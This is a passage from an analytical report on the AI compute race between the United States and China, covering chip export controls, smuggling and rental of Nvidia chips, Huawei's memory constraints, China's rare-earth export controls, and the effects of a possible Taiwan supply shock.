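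China's electricity could matter a great deal if the contest lasts into the 2030s and China learns to make far more and better chips. But this advantage may come too late if the AI Futures Project is right that AI could take over most software work at a leading company by 2028.

### Where researchers train and work

China educates more of the leading AI researchers than the United States does, but more of them work in the United States. The think tank MacroPolo studied researchers who had papers accepted at NeurIPS, a major AI conference, in 2022. Among the top fifth, 47% had taken their first degree in China and 18% in the United States. But only 28% worked in China, while 42% worked in the United States.

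Those figures are four years old, and the flow of people has changed since. Stanford HAI found that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States had fallen by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the last year. About half of the total drop came in that last year. The United States still has more AI talent than any other country and will keep that lead for a while even if few newcomers arrive, because most of the people it attracted earlier are still there.

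China's researchers have also become more influential. They produced 41 of the 100 most-cited AI papers in 2024, up from 33 in 2021. But citations only measure published work, and the leading American companies publish less and less about how they build their best models.

Europe has plenty of skilled people. Switzerland and Singapore have the most AI researchers and developers per head in the world. But European organisations produced only two notable models in 2025, compared with 50 from the United States and 30 from China. Researchers who want to train the largest models tend to go where the chips and money are, which is one reason computing power, money and people are hard to separate.

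### Europe's gigafactories

The European Commission's main response to the shortage of compute is to help pay for AI gigafactories. In 2025 it planned a €20 billion fund to support up to five, each with about 100,000 advanced chips. If they used Nvidia's B200 or B300 chips, which Cottier and Bye rate at about 2.5 H100s each, one gigafactory would hold 250,000 H100-equivalents, three times as many as Horinger. All five would hold 1.25 million, slightly more than Colossus 2 alone has today. Newer chips would raise that total, but American companies will buy them too.

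Europe 2031 forecasts that the continent's AI data centres will grow from about 2 gigawatts at the end of 2026 to almost 21 by 2031, with more than a third of the capacity in France. Europe's share of global capacity would rise to 8% in 2028, but then fall back to just above 5%, barely higher than it is now, because other regions are building so quickly. The forecast generously assumes that most of the announced projects go ahead, though it may also miss some that aren't public yet.

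The project also describes a scenario in which a more ambitious Europe reaches a 15% share by 2031, mostly by reducing America's share. Even if governments had decided on this in 2026, most of the extra data centres would not open until 2030 or 2031.

### What could change within two years

Money can move faster than computing power or people. DeepSeek raised about $7 billion in its first funding round and more within months. Governments can also find large sums quickly when they want to, but money buys little computing power if nobody will sell the chips.

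Shares of compute can also change quickly. New computing capacity is doubling every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. At that rate, about 84% of the compute two years from now will come from chips that haven't been sold yet, so a change in American policy could have a large effect. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimated that a January rule could allow China to buy up to a million chips such as Nvidia's H200. Each has about the same raw speed as an H100, so the full million would have increased China's compute by about half from its level at the end of 2025.

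Data centres and their power supplies take a long time to build. Those at Horinger each took about two years to go from the start of construction to full use, so most of the capacity that will be running in late 2028 is already planned or under construction. Researchers can change employers in weeks, but a country that wants many more experienced researchers must either attract them from abroad or spend years training them.

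The ability to make advanced chips is the hardest input to change. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) projects that Huawei will produce roughly 1/25 as much compute as Nvidia this year. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that even a hundredfold rise in Huawei's output by 2027 would leave it at less than half of Nvidia's. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* reports that the software for Chinese chips is buggy and poorly documented. Developers who have built their tools around Nvidia's software are also slow to switch. Europe has a milder version of the problem, since it designs few AI chips of its own but can buy American ones.

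## Have American export controls held China back?

American export controls have left Chinese developers with less computing power than they would otherwise have bought, and the shortage will probably get worse. It is much harder to show that the controls have changed who leads in AI. Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average since 2023, but that gap is consistent both with the controls working and with their making no difference.

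### Four years of rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The law firm Morrison Foerster's briefing *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the purpose as limiting the compute Chinese companies can get for frontier models.

The first rule covered chips that were fast at both arithmetic and exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia kept the arithmetic speed, slowed the data links, and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese customers bought about 116,000 H800s before BIS banned them a year later. Nvidia then designed the H20, which had about 15% of the H200's arithmetic speed but very fast memory, and sold about 1.5 million of them in China by April 2025.

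| Date | American action | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Ban on chips fast in both arithmetic and data links | A800 and H800 |
| October 2023 | Stricter speed limits, and a ban on sales to Chinese companies' foreign branches | H20, and renting chips abroad |
| December 2024 | Controls on high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking equipment | Stockpiles |
| January 2025 | Checks on who orders chips from contract factories, and a worldwide licensing scheme | The government never enforced the worldwide scheme |
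| April 2025 | Licence requirement for the H20 | Smuggling and renting |
| July 2025 | Sales of the H20 allowed again | H20, until Beijing restricted it |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case licences for the H200 | H200, for approved buyers |
| November 2026 | Limits on renting chips to Chinese companies, and licences for five more countries | Small rentals |

Washington reversed itself twice, on the H20 and on the H200, and neither reversal brought many chips into China. Under the H200 rule in the Federal Register (2026), BIS reviewed each licence application instead of presuming it would refuse. Sellers had to show that exports would not delay American orders. They could ship China no more than half as many chips as they sent to American customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States had to test each shipment. The chips therefore passed through the United States, where the government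 collected a 25% tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

*US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported that deliveries of Nvidia's H200 chips to China were still negligible in July 2026. ByteDance and Tencent received the first chips in August. The United States allowed each company up to 100,000, but each had to keep most of them outside mainland China, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026).

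Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of US-approved AI chips in the quarter to 25 October and then stopped. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, did not explain why. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that about 600,000 H200s remained in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. An H200 has about the same raw speed as an H100, so those H200s have nearly as much computing power as smugglers are thought to have brought into China by the end of 2025. American controls are therefore not the only reason Chinese developers are short of chips today.

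The newest rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Chip exporters now need a licence to supply a data centre that they know will provide a large amount of compute to companies headquartered in China. They also need one to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer is American. In its press release, BIS (2026) calls the hardware "super intelligence (SI) chips", which shows that trade regulators have adopted the language of the race.

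### Chips, memory and machines

A ban on finished chips would achieve little if China could make equally good ones itself, so the United States and its allies also restrict the lithography machines and high-bandwidth memory needed to make such chips.

Lithography machines use light to print circuits on silicon. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest patterns, and the Dutch government has never let it ship one to China. Since 2023 the Dutch have also required ASML to get a licence to export its more advanced immersion machines, an older type that uses deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. China can still buy some DUV machines. McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, expects Congress to pass the MATCH Act by the end of the year. The act would ban exports of all ASML immersion machines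 to China.

SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, lacks EUV machines, so it prints one layer of a chip in several passes, which takes longer and creates more chances for error. According to Epoch AI, SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, while the process that the Taiwanese company TSMC will use for Nvidia's next chips fits 224 million. Epoch expects TSMC to keep this twofold advantage through 2030.

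High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of memory chips stacked beside the processor. Without it, a fast processor spends much of its time waiting for data. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) restricted exports of HBM to China in December 2024. China's largest memory maker, CXMT, is only beginning to produce HBM in quantity, and its technology is two generations behind.

Memory now limits Huawei's AI chip production more than processors do. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, calculated that SMIC could make tens of millions of processor dies a year for Huawei if it used all its advanced capacity for them. Huawei has far too little high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for that many. Epoch estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, and that only 240,000 of them will have Chinese HBM.

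| Huawei chip | Units in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled or smuggled HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Those 1.5 million chips amount to about 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of the 23 million that Nvidia will produce. If Huawei could use only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its share would be about 0.5% this year and perhaps 1% in 2028.

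Epoch splits that gap into two parts, how much usable memory each company has and how much computing power it attaches to each gigabyte. In 2026 Nvidia has about 73 times as much HBM as Chinese suppliers can give Huawei, and 2.7 times as much compute per gigabyte, for a total gap of about 200 times. By 2028 Chinese factories should have cut the memory gap to 11 times, but Nvidia's chips will have improved to nine times as much compute per gigabyte as Huawei's, so the total gap would still be about 100 times. More memory would solve only part of Huawei's problem, because its processors would still be weaker.

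The 1% forecast is low because it leaves out smuggled HBM and chips with ordinary memory, which make up half of Huawei's production this year. But even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese factories supplied, at a cost of more than $40 billion, it would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output. The comparison also covers only Huawei and Nvidia. Huawei accounts for a little over three-quarters of the Chinese chips in ChinaTalk's count, and American companies also use chips from Google, Amazon and AMD.

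Huawei plans to double the performance of its chips with each generation until the Ascend 970 in late 2028. That chip would come close to Nvidia's B200, which appeared in late 2024. Since SMIC's next process improves density by only about 20%, most of the gain must come from larger chips or more chips per package. Huawei also plans to stack layers of circuits vertically, but not in its AI chips until 2030, two years after Nvidia is due to do so.

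Huawei is more competitive in linking chips together. It planned to ship systems of up to 8,192 chips in late 2026, while Nvidia connects 72 in its standard rack. The numbers aren't directly comparable, because any two chips in Nvidia's rack can communicate at full speed, but in Huawei's system the speed depends on how far apart the chips are.

### Smuggling

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged the smuggling at a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 3 December 2026, saying, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). In his written testimony, he said he believed that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it thought would divert them to China (Huang 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). He added that no company could stop smuggling alone. According to McGuire,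 Huang could not or would not say how many chips had gone to China, which was the most important thing the senators wanted to know.

Many of the senators' questions concerned Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. According to McGuire, a new Singaporean company took over its ownership in November 2023, three weeks after BIS banned sales to Chinese companies anywhere in the world. Megaspeed had only $5.7 million in cash at the end of that year, but it won Alibaba as its main customer, raised billions of dollars and spent them on AI chips. It needed no licence for the chips because it was Singaporean on paper. By late 2025 it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could find only about 86,000 in Megaspeed's data centres. Nobody has proved where the other 50,000 went. Huang said that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips and that Nvidia was still investigating.

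Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates in two ways how much AI computing power was smuggled into China through 2025. The first starts with the almost 300,000 H100-equivalents covered by indictments and press investigations. Epoch lowers that figure because some allegations may be false, then raises it because investigators probably find only about a quarter of all smuggling, which gives about 530,000. The second multiplies the number of dealers inside China by how much each one sells, which gives about 700,000. Combining the two gives a median of 660,000, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

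The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. If investigators found 80% of smuggled chips, the total would be only a little larger than the number in known cases. If they found 10%, smuggling could be China's largest source of AI chips.

Smuggling also grew as the rules tightened. Epoch estimates that smugglers brought 159,000 H100-equivalents into China in 2024 and 480,000 in 2025, when the United States blocked the H20 and Nvidia's much faster Blackwell chips became widely available.

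### China without the smuggled chips

Based on Epoch's figures, China would have had roughly 1.15 million H100-equivalents of compute without smuggling. This estimate comes from the known smuggling cases, which total almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, about a quarter of what China had imported legally or made itself. Adding the median estimate for smuggling brings China's total to 1.81 million, 36% of it smuggled. ChinaTalk's separate count reaches almost the same total with fewer smuggled chips.

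| Compute at the end of 2025, in H100-equivalents | Epoch AI | ChinaTalk |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports and domestic chips | About 1.15 million | 1.36 million |
| Smuggled chips | 660,000 | 452,000 |
| Total in China | 1.81 million | 1.82 million |
| Share lost without smuggling | 36% | 25% |
| Rented abroad | Not counted | 1.03 million |

The matching totals are weaker confirmation than they look, because ChinaTalk took its figures for Nvidia's legal sales and for Huawei from Epoch.

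If China's stock of compute doubles every nine months, as new capacity does worldwide, smuggling added about six months of growth, the time needed to go from 1.15 million to 1.81 million (9 × log<sub>2</sub>(1.81 / 1.15)). The low end of Epoch's range gives three months and the high end eleven. But China's models would not have been six months further behind without smuggling, because some buyers would have rented chips or bought Huawei's instead, and capability depends on more than compute. Still, smuggled chips are mostly Nvidia's best, which suit training, so they may have mattered more to the leading developers than their share of the total suggests.

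### Renting and stockpiling

Chinese companies have probably obtained more compute by renting it than by smuggling chips. ChinaTalk estimates that they could use about 1 million H100-equivalents (range 600,000 to 1.8 million) in foreign data centres, mostly in Southeast Asia. Renting was generally legal until November 2026 and gave Chinese developers access to the newest chips.

Distance should not stop Chinese developers from training large models on chips rented abroad. During training, the chips mainly need fast connections to each other, and they can all be in the same building in Malaysia. ChinaTalk doubted that such training would work, because of the delay in sending data between countries. One of its readers disagreed, and said that Chinese limits on sending user data abroad were probably a bigger problem.

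The November rule sets a limit of 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. An H100 scores about 16,000, so the limit equals roughly 750 H100s in one data centre or a group of linked ones. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) estimates that the main training run for a model like Kimi K3 takes about 2.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. At 40% of full speed, 750 H100s would need about two and a half years to do that. A company could rent smaller numbers of chips in many unconnected data centres to serve its customers, but it couldn't easily train a frontier model that way.

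Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. The rule could take a lot of compute away from Chinese companies within months if BIS refuses the licences and finds out who is really renting.

Stockpiles have softened the effect of each new restriction. Before the controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) took effect in December 2024, Chinese companies bought more than 10 million stacks of it, enough for 1 to 2 million Huawei chips. Huawei also stockpiled processor dies made by TSMC. Epoch expects the memory stockpile to run out in 2026. If it is right, the HBM controls will not have their full effect on China's chip supply until 2027, and the full effect on its models will come later.

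### The case that controls help Chinese chipmakers

Huang has long argued that the controls defeat their own purpose. In April 2026 he called giving up the Chinese market "a disservice to our country", and he repeated to the Senate that the world should build on American technology. The economic argument is that a ban on Nvidia's chips gives Huawei customers it could not have won in open competition. Huawei can then use the revenue and the customers' complaints to improve its chips.

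Epoch expects Huawei to remain far behind, but takes seriously the argument that export controls could help it improve. Much of Nvidia's advantage comes from its software, which improved because leading AI developers kept finding faults in it. If controls push Chinese developers onto Huawei's chips, Huawei's software could improve in the same way. Chinese developers also publish more about their methods than American ones do, which would help Huawei design chips for future models.

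There are signs that this has begun. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and are starting to train them. CXMT's shares rose almost 500% on their first day of trading in 2026, and ByteDance signed a $7 billion contract for its memory chips. The best example is Meituan's LongCat 2.0, which the company says it trained on more than 50,000 Chinese chips. Cunningham finds this claim technically plausible and estimates that the final run took about 33 days. But LongCat is well below the frontier, and Meituan hasn't disclosed how efficiently it used the chips.

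Cunningham also finds that the disadvantage of Chinese chips depends on the task. One of Nvidia's GB300s does the work of three to five Huawei chips when answering users, but eight to ten when training a frontier model. Much of the later stage of training consists of generating huge numbers of trial answers, which is closer to answering users than to initial training. As developers rely more on that stage, Huawei's chips become more useful to them.

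Other evidence also suggests that Huawei has not caught up. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they never completed a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. A Huawei executive has claimed that Chinese chipmakers have largely overcome the American curbs, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*, but Huawei has a commercial interest in saying so because it sells chips. Nvidia has an even larger interest in having the controls lifted, so its opinion of them should count for less than the production figures, which show that Huawei cannot make enough chips even for China.

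The controls may also have helped China's chip industry less than either side claims. China's government had named high-end chips as a weakness in its 2017 AI plan, five years before the first AI chip controls, and would have supported Chinese chipmakers anyway. The controls did bring those chipmakers customers, since Alibaba and ByteDance had little reason to buy a worse chip while they could still get a better one.

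### What DeepSeek shows

Both sides of this argument cite R1, the reasoning model DeepSeek released in January 2025, about four months after OpenAI previewed its first. According to DeepSeek's technical report, the company trained R1's base model on 2,048 H800 chips in about two months. Its engineers stored many numbers in eight bits instead of 16 and wrote special code to make up for the H800's slow data links. Critics of the controls concluded that Chinese engineers had learned to use chips more efficiently because they had fewer of them.

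However, the H800s were legal when Nvidia sold them, so R1 is good evidence that the 2022 rule was weak but reveals little about the stricter rules that followed. DeepSeek needed less than 2% of the H800s that ChinaTalk estimates China bought, so even a ban that stopped most of those sales might not have stopped R1. DeepSeek also published its methods, so an American company with ten times as many chips can use them too and keep its advantage.

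Later models would be a better test if we knew which chips DeepSeek had used to train them. Firstpost reports that a senior American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained a more recent model on Blackwell chips in mainland China, where BIS has never allowed their sale. If the official is right, the model shows how well Chinese developers can evade the controls rather than manage without American chips. DeepSeek says it optimised V4 for Huawei's chips, but that doesn't establish which chips it used for the initial training. Cunningham thinks DeepSeek and Moonshot still keep Nvidia's chips for their most important training runs.

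DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, blames a shortage of computing power for nearly all of China's AI gap with the US. "The biggest gap between us and the US lies in resources," he told investors in May 2026, according to minutes quoted in Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*. He attributed even the differences in talent and applications to computing power. He also said DeepSeek had been allocated about 16,000 Huawei chips, equal to some 4,000 of Nvidia's recent ones, compared with more than 100,000 for OpenAI's Astra.

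The leaked minutes remain unconfirmed, though Fortune (2026) reports that DeepSeek paused its next funding round partly because Liang was frustrated about the leak. He was asking investors for money to buy compute, which gave him a reason to stress the shortage. He blamed the shortage partly on American rules that stop Chinese companies from buying the best chips and partly on Chinese companies investing less in AI, and lifting the controls would remove only the first cause.

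### Why a steady lag proves so little

Chinese developers are seven months behind American ones, but this lag doesn't show whether export controls have held them back. The controls may have caused the lag by restricting the supply of chips, in which case Chinese developers would have caught up without them. The lag may instead be the time it takes ideas to spread from American developers, in which case the controls have made no difference. Or the controls may have slowed Chinese developers a great deal, and they made up the loss with efficient methods and by training on the outputs of American models. We can't tell which explanation is right because we can't observe how China would have done without the controls.

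Europe is the nearest thing to a comparison for how Chinese companies would have done without export controls. Mistral can buy as many Nvidia chips as it can afford, yet in April 2026 it was 16 months behind the American frontier. But Mistral has far less money than Alibaba or ByteDance, so its record doesn't show that they would have fallen behind too.

The price of smuggled chips is strong evidence that the controls reduce China's compute. These chips can sell in China for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, which buyers would not pay if legal chips were good enough and easy to get. But the markup doesn't measure how much better Chinese models would be with more compute.

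If the controls have halved China's compute, a rough calculation suggests that they have added about one and a half to three months to its lag. Training compute doubles in a little under six months, so halving China's supply would add that much to the lag if only compute mattered. But by the same reasoning, the sevenfold American advantage in compute would produce a lag of 16 months, two to four times the real one, so the estimate is reduced by the same factor. On these assumptions, American companies would still have been ahead without the controls. If the controls have reduced China's compute by much more than half, they could account for most of the lag.

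The effect of the controls may also grow. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* judges them by whether they help the United States reach AGI first. It argues that each country's total number of chips matters less than whether China can gather enough for one developer to match its American rivals. It predicts that China will manage this in the short run with a mix of smuggled, modified and domestic chips, but that this approach will fail in the long run because a single frontier model might need millions of chips by 2030.

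The short-run forecast now looks too optimistic about China. CSIS thought China could probably already build clusters as large as the biggest American ones, but Huawei's Horinger site has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2. The long-run forecast looks stronger. Cunningham estimates that 50,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DTs, about a sixth of this year's production, could complete a training run the size of Kimi K3's in 49 days. GPT-6 Astra took about 39 times as many operations, so the same chips would need more than five years to train it. Chinese developers could avoid this problem by finding a way to build AGI with much less compute, which CSIS considers the greatest danger for the United States.

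The coming year should provide better evidence than the past four. Huawei's stockpile of foreign memory is running out just as Chinese companies are losing access to rented chips. If the controls matter, Chinese models released in late 2027 should be further behind American ones than those released in 2026 were, unless Beijing lets in the H200s now in Hong Kong. The wider gap in the autumn of 2026 came too early for the November rule to have caused it.

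## What do China's own export controls and sanctions do?

China's export controls have given Beijing bargaining power over trade and chip rules, but there is little sign that they have slowed American AI. Beijing requires licences for minerals that go into chips and data centres, and it wrote much harsher rules but then suspended them. It also limits how many Nvidia chips its own companies may buy, which probably slows Chinese developers somewhat.

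### Minerals under licence

China's Commerce Ministry began restricting exports in July 2023 with gallium and germanium, two metals used in specialised chips and optical parts. CSIS's *Mineral Demands for Resilient Semiconductor Supply Chains* describes the measure as a licensing requirement with a "presumption of approval", which let officials reduce exports without announcing a ban. The ministry banned sales of both metals to the United States on 3 December 2024, one day after Washington restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking equipment. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the ministry restricted tungsten, indium and several other metals on 4 February 2025, this time in response to American tariffs.

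Rare earths, a group of 17 metals, give China more leverage. China refines more than 90% of the world's supply, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). Since April 2025, China has required exporters to have a licence for seven of these metals, including dysprosium and terbium, which help magnets keep their strength when hot.

On 9 October 2025 the ministry extended its controls much further. Under MOFCOM's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), a factory outside China would have needed Beijing's permission to export certain goods containing even traces of some Chinese rare earths. Officials would have decided case by case for the most advanced chips and the machines that make them. Foreign exporters would also have had to tell their customers in writing which Chinese rules applied to the goods, according to White & Case's *China imposes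 extraterritorial jurisdiction and a 50% Rule for export controls*. The United States has long claimed similar power over foreign-made chips.

The part covering foreign-made goods was due to start on 1 December 2025 but did not. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in South Korea, the ministry suspended the October measures on 7 November for a year. On 9 November 2026 it extended the suspension by two months while negotiating a longer trade deal with Washington (AsiaOne, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, 2026). It then did the same for the 2024 ban on gallium and germanium, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

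| Announced | What the measure covers | Legal form | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Gallium and germanium | Export licence | In force |
| December 2024 | Gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials sold to the US | Ban in principle | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| December 2024 | Goods with military uses sold to the US military | Ban | In force |
| April 2025 | Seven rare earths | Export licence, case by case | In force |
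| October 2025 | Five more rare earths, some processing equipment, battery and graphite materials | Export licence | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| October 2025 | Foreign-made goods containing Chinese rare earths | Chinese licence for foreign exporters | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

### From a mine to a data centre

A rare-earth restriction would affect an AI data centre through a chain of suppliers. Chinese refineries sell dysprosium to magnet makers, whose magnets go into small, precise motors for hard drives, cooling fans, pumps and the machines that position silicon wafers during chipmaking. Chip factories also use rare earths in sputtering targets, blocks of material that a machine bombards so that atoms fly off and coat the wafer. Yttrium, another of the seven metals that require an export licence, protects the blades of the gas turbines that power some data centres.

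A restriction on rare earths would have little effect on a data centre that is already running, because its chips don't use up rare earths as they work. It would need new magnets only when a fan or a drive broke. A shortage would affect chip factories sooner, since they have to keep replacing their sputtering targets. It would then delay new chipmaking machines, and so the factories that have not opened yet. The restriction would therefore mainly harm chip production in later years.

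Some of these parts have substitutes. Solid-state drives store data without a motor, and fans can use weaker magnets if they are made larger. Replacing a magnet in a lithography machine is much harder, because the manufacturer designed the whole machine around very exact movements.

Companies rarely publish the size of their stockpiles, so the effects of past restrictions are the best evidence of how long those stockpiles last. Carmakers ran short quickly. Ford closed its Chicago factory for a week in May 2025 for lack of magnets, weeks after the April licensing began. AI companies have coped better. China's ban on gallium and germanium sales to the United States lasted eleven months, and the rare-earth licences have now been in force for 20 months, yet American companies have added computing power faster than ever. Stockpiles, metal arriving through other countries, or Beijing approving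 enough licences may have helped them. Data-centre builders can also outbid carmakers for scarce magnets, because magnets are a tiny part of an AI server's cost.

None of this shows what would happen if Beijing stopped exports completely for several years. *New report shows US chip industry’s reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that more than 5% of the equipment and materials supplied to American chipmakers comes from China. Even a small share can matter, because a chip factory can stop if it lacks one cheap ingredient. AEI's *No Gas, No Chips* (2026) gives the example of speciality gases and chemicals, a $5 billion industry on which the $1 trillion chip industry depends. China could also restrict manufactured parts. USCC's *Chained to China* (2025), a report to the US Congress, identifies printed circuit boards as one weak point and predicts that older types of chip will become another.

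### Bargaining or slowing rivals?

The timing of the controls suggests that Beijing uses them mainly to bargain. It announced the bans of December 2024 and February 2025 within a day or so of American measures, and suspended the October 2025 rules after a summit. *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (Alaska Native News, 2026) quotes analysts who noted that the latest extension roughly matches the length of the trade truce. If Beijing wanted to slow American AI as much as possible, it would have had no reason to keep pausing its strongest measures.

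China's threat to restrict exports has also worked at least once. As part of the 2025 truce, Washington suspended for a year a rule that extended its trade blacklists to companies at least half owned by blacklisted ones. But China's leverage has limits. The American rule against renting large amounts of compute to Chinese companies took effect on 19 November 2026, and five days later Beijing still extended its suspension of the gallium and germanium ban. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) says American technology controls could move towards deals with China or strict enforcement, and predicts something in between. Beijing benefits from its own controls if they push Washington towards deals.

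Some evidence does suggest that Beijing cared about more than tariffs. The October rules singled out advanced chips and AI, and the ban on sales to the American military has never been suspended. Europe has also suffered, although the dispute was mostly between the United States and China. *Tech War 2.0* (2025), from EUISS, the EU's foreign-policy research institute, describes how Beijing sharply reduced exports of rare earths and germanium during 2025 and learned that it could disrupt European industry without much harm to itself. Most of the damage fell on manufacturers, though, and Mistral is behind the leading AI companies much more because it lacks money and chips than because of rare-earth shortages.

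Beijing also has a reason to threaten more often than it acts, because every real shortage encourages other countries to open mines and refineries. They already know how to build them, though it takes years. China could need far longer to catch up with ASML's best lithography machines. Camba (2026), in *The Burn and the Choke*, argues that American chip controls will outlast China's rare-earth weapon. A guest on Sinica Podcast's *The China Chokepoints Nobody's Watching* thinks Beijing can use critical minerals as leverage for years at least. Both could be right, and if AGI is only a few years away, a few years of leverage would be enough.

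### Sanctions, people and companies

China's sanctions on individual foreign companies have had narrower effects. In May 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying from Micron, an American memory maker, after a security review. In October 2025 the Commerce Ministry put TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart to study them, on its "unreliable entity list", which bars Chinese organisations from doing business with listed companies. Micron lost customers, and outsiders may now find it harder to study Huawei's chips, but neither measure prevents an American developer from training a model.

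Beijing also tries to keep AI technology and experts in China. In August 2020 it began requiring companies to get a licence to export several AI technologies, including the kind of recommendation system that TikTok uses. In January 2026 the Commerce Ministry announced a review of Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI agent company that had moved from China to Singapore. The review showed founders that leaving the country does not necessarily free them from Chinese law. Beijing has also reportedly advised leading researchers not to visit the United States, though no published rule contains this advice.

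These limits could help China in a long contest by keeping skilled people in the country. But a Chinese founder who cannot sell to a foreign buyer or move abroad will find it harder to raise foreign money and rent foreign chips.

### Refusing Nvidia's chips

Beijing has restricted purchases of Nvidia's chips through meetings, security warnings and private instructions, but has never published a general ban. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, and that September the *Financial Times* reported that the regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for China. When Washington approved the more powerful H200, Beijing "deliberately restricted" purchases of it, according to *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026).

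By July 2026 the shortage of computing power was serious enough that Beijing eased its restrictions slightly. It told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy some H200s if they stated how many they needed and why. The total might be less than 200,000 (The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026)). This account comes from two unnamed people who spoke to The Information, but James reported that deliveries did begin in August, under import licences that officials granted case by case.

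By a rough calculation, getting 200,000 H200s instead of the full million that the American rule might have allowed would add about three to six weeks to China's lag. The 200,000 would have raised China's stock at the end of 2025 from about 1.8 million H100-equivalents to 2 million, while a million would have raised it to 2.8 million, 40% more. The estimate assumes that halving China's compute adds one and a half to three months to its lag. The delay for a single developer could be longer, because H200s are better than Huawei's chips for the largest training runs.

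Refusing Nvidia's chips helps China mainly in the longer term, because Chinese chipmakers can invest in new factories knowing that buyers will not leave them for Nvidia. The benefit usually cited is more customers for Huawei, but Huawei already sells every chip it can make, so the refusal adds few sales today. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for at least the next few years whenever they can get them, so without government pressure they would switch to Chinese chips slowly.

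Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, suggested to Time that Beijing may also want to look as though it might block the chips in order to push Chinese companies towards domestic suppliers and persuade Washington that China does not need American chips. If so, some of the refusal is for show, and the approvals in July are a better guide to what Beijing thinks it needs.

A secure chip supply in the 2030s is worth a few weeks' delay. Beijing seems willing to risk that AGI will arrive before Chinese factories catch up and that those few weeks will decide which country gets there first, the only case in which the delay would be a mistake.

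### If Taiwan stopped exporting chips

An attack on Taiwan or a blockade would disrupt AI far more than any of these controls, because Taiwanese factories package nearly all of the world's advanced AI chips. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. Daniel Carey, who did the study, modelled both a Taiwan shock and a decoupling, in which countries stop trading chips with each other.

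He traced chips through input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other. Suppose a carmaker spends 2 cents of every dollar of sales on chips and 10 cents on electronic parts, and the makers of those parts spend 20% of their revenue on chips. Each dollar of car sales then depends on 4 cents of chips, twice what the carmaker buys directly. Economists usually repeat this calculation for the suppliers' suppliers and so on. If A is the table of direct purchases per dollar of output, the full requirement is I + A + A<sup>2</sup> + …, which adds up to (I − A)<sup>−1</sup>, where I stands for the output itself.

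China probably comes out as more exposed because so much of its economy is manufacturing products that contain chips, such as phones, computers and cars. But the estimate covers whole economies, and AI developers' exposure is different. American developers depend on Taiwan for almost all their new chips, while Huawei now gets its processors made in China.

If Taiwan's exports had stopped at the end of 2025, the United States would have started 2026 with about seven times China's AI computing power but added very few chips. Huawei's 2026 production, about 880,000 H100-equivalents, would have increased China's stock by about half and cut the American advantage to a little under five times. So a blockade could hurt China's economy more than America's and still narrow the gap in AI compute, though it would slow everyone down and leave the United States well ahead after a year.

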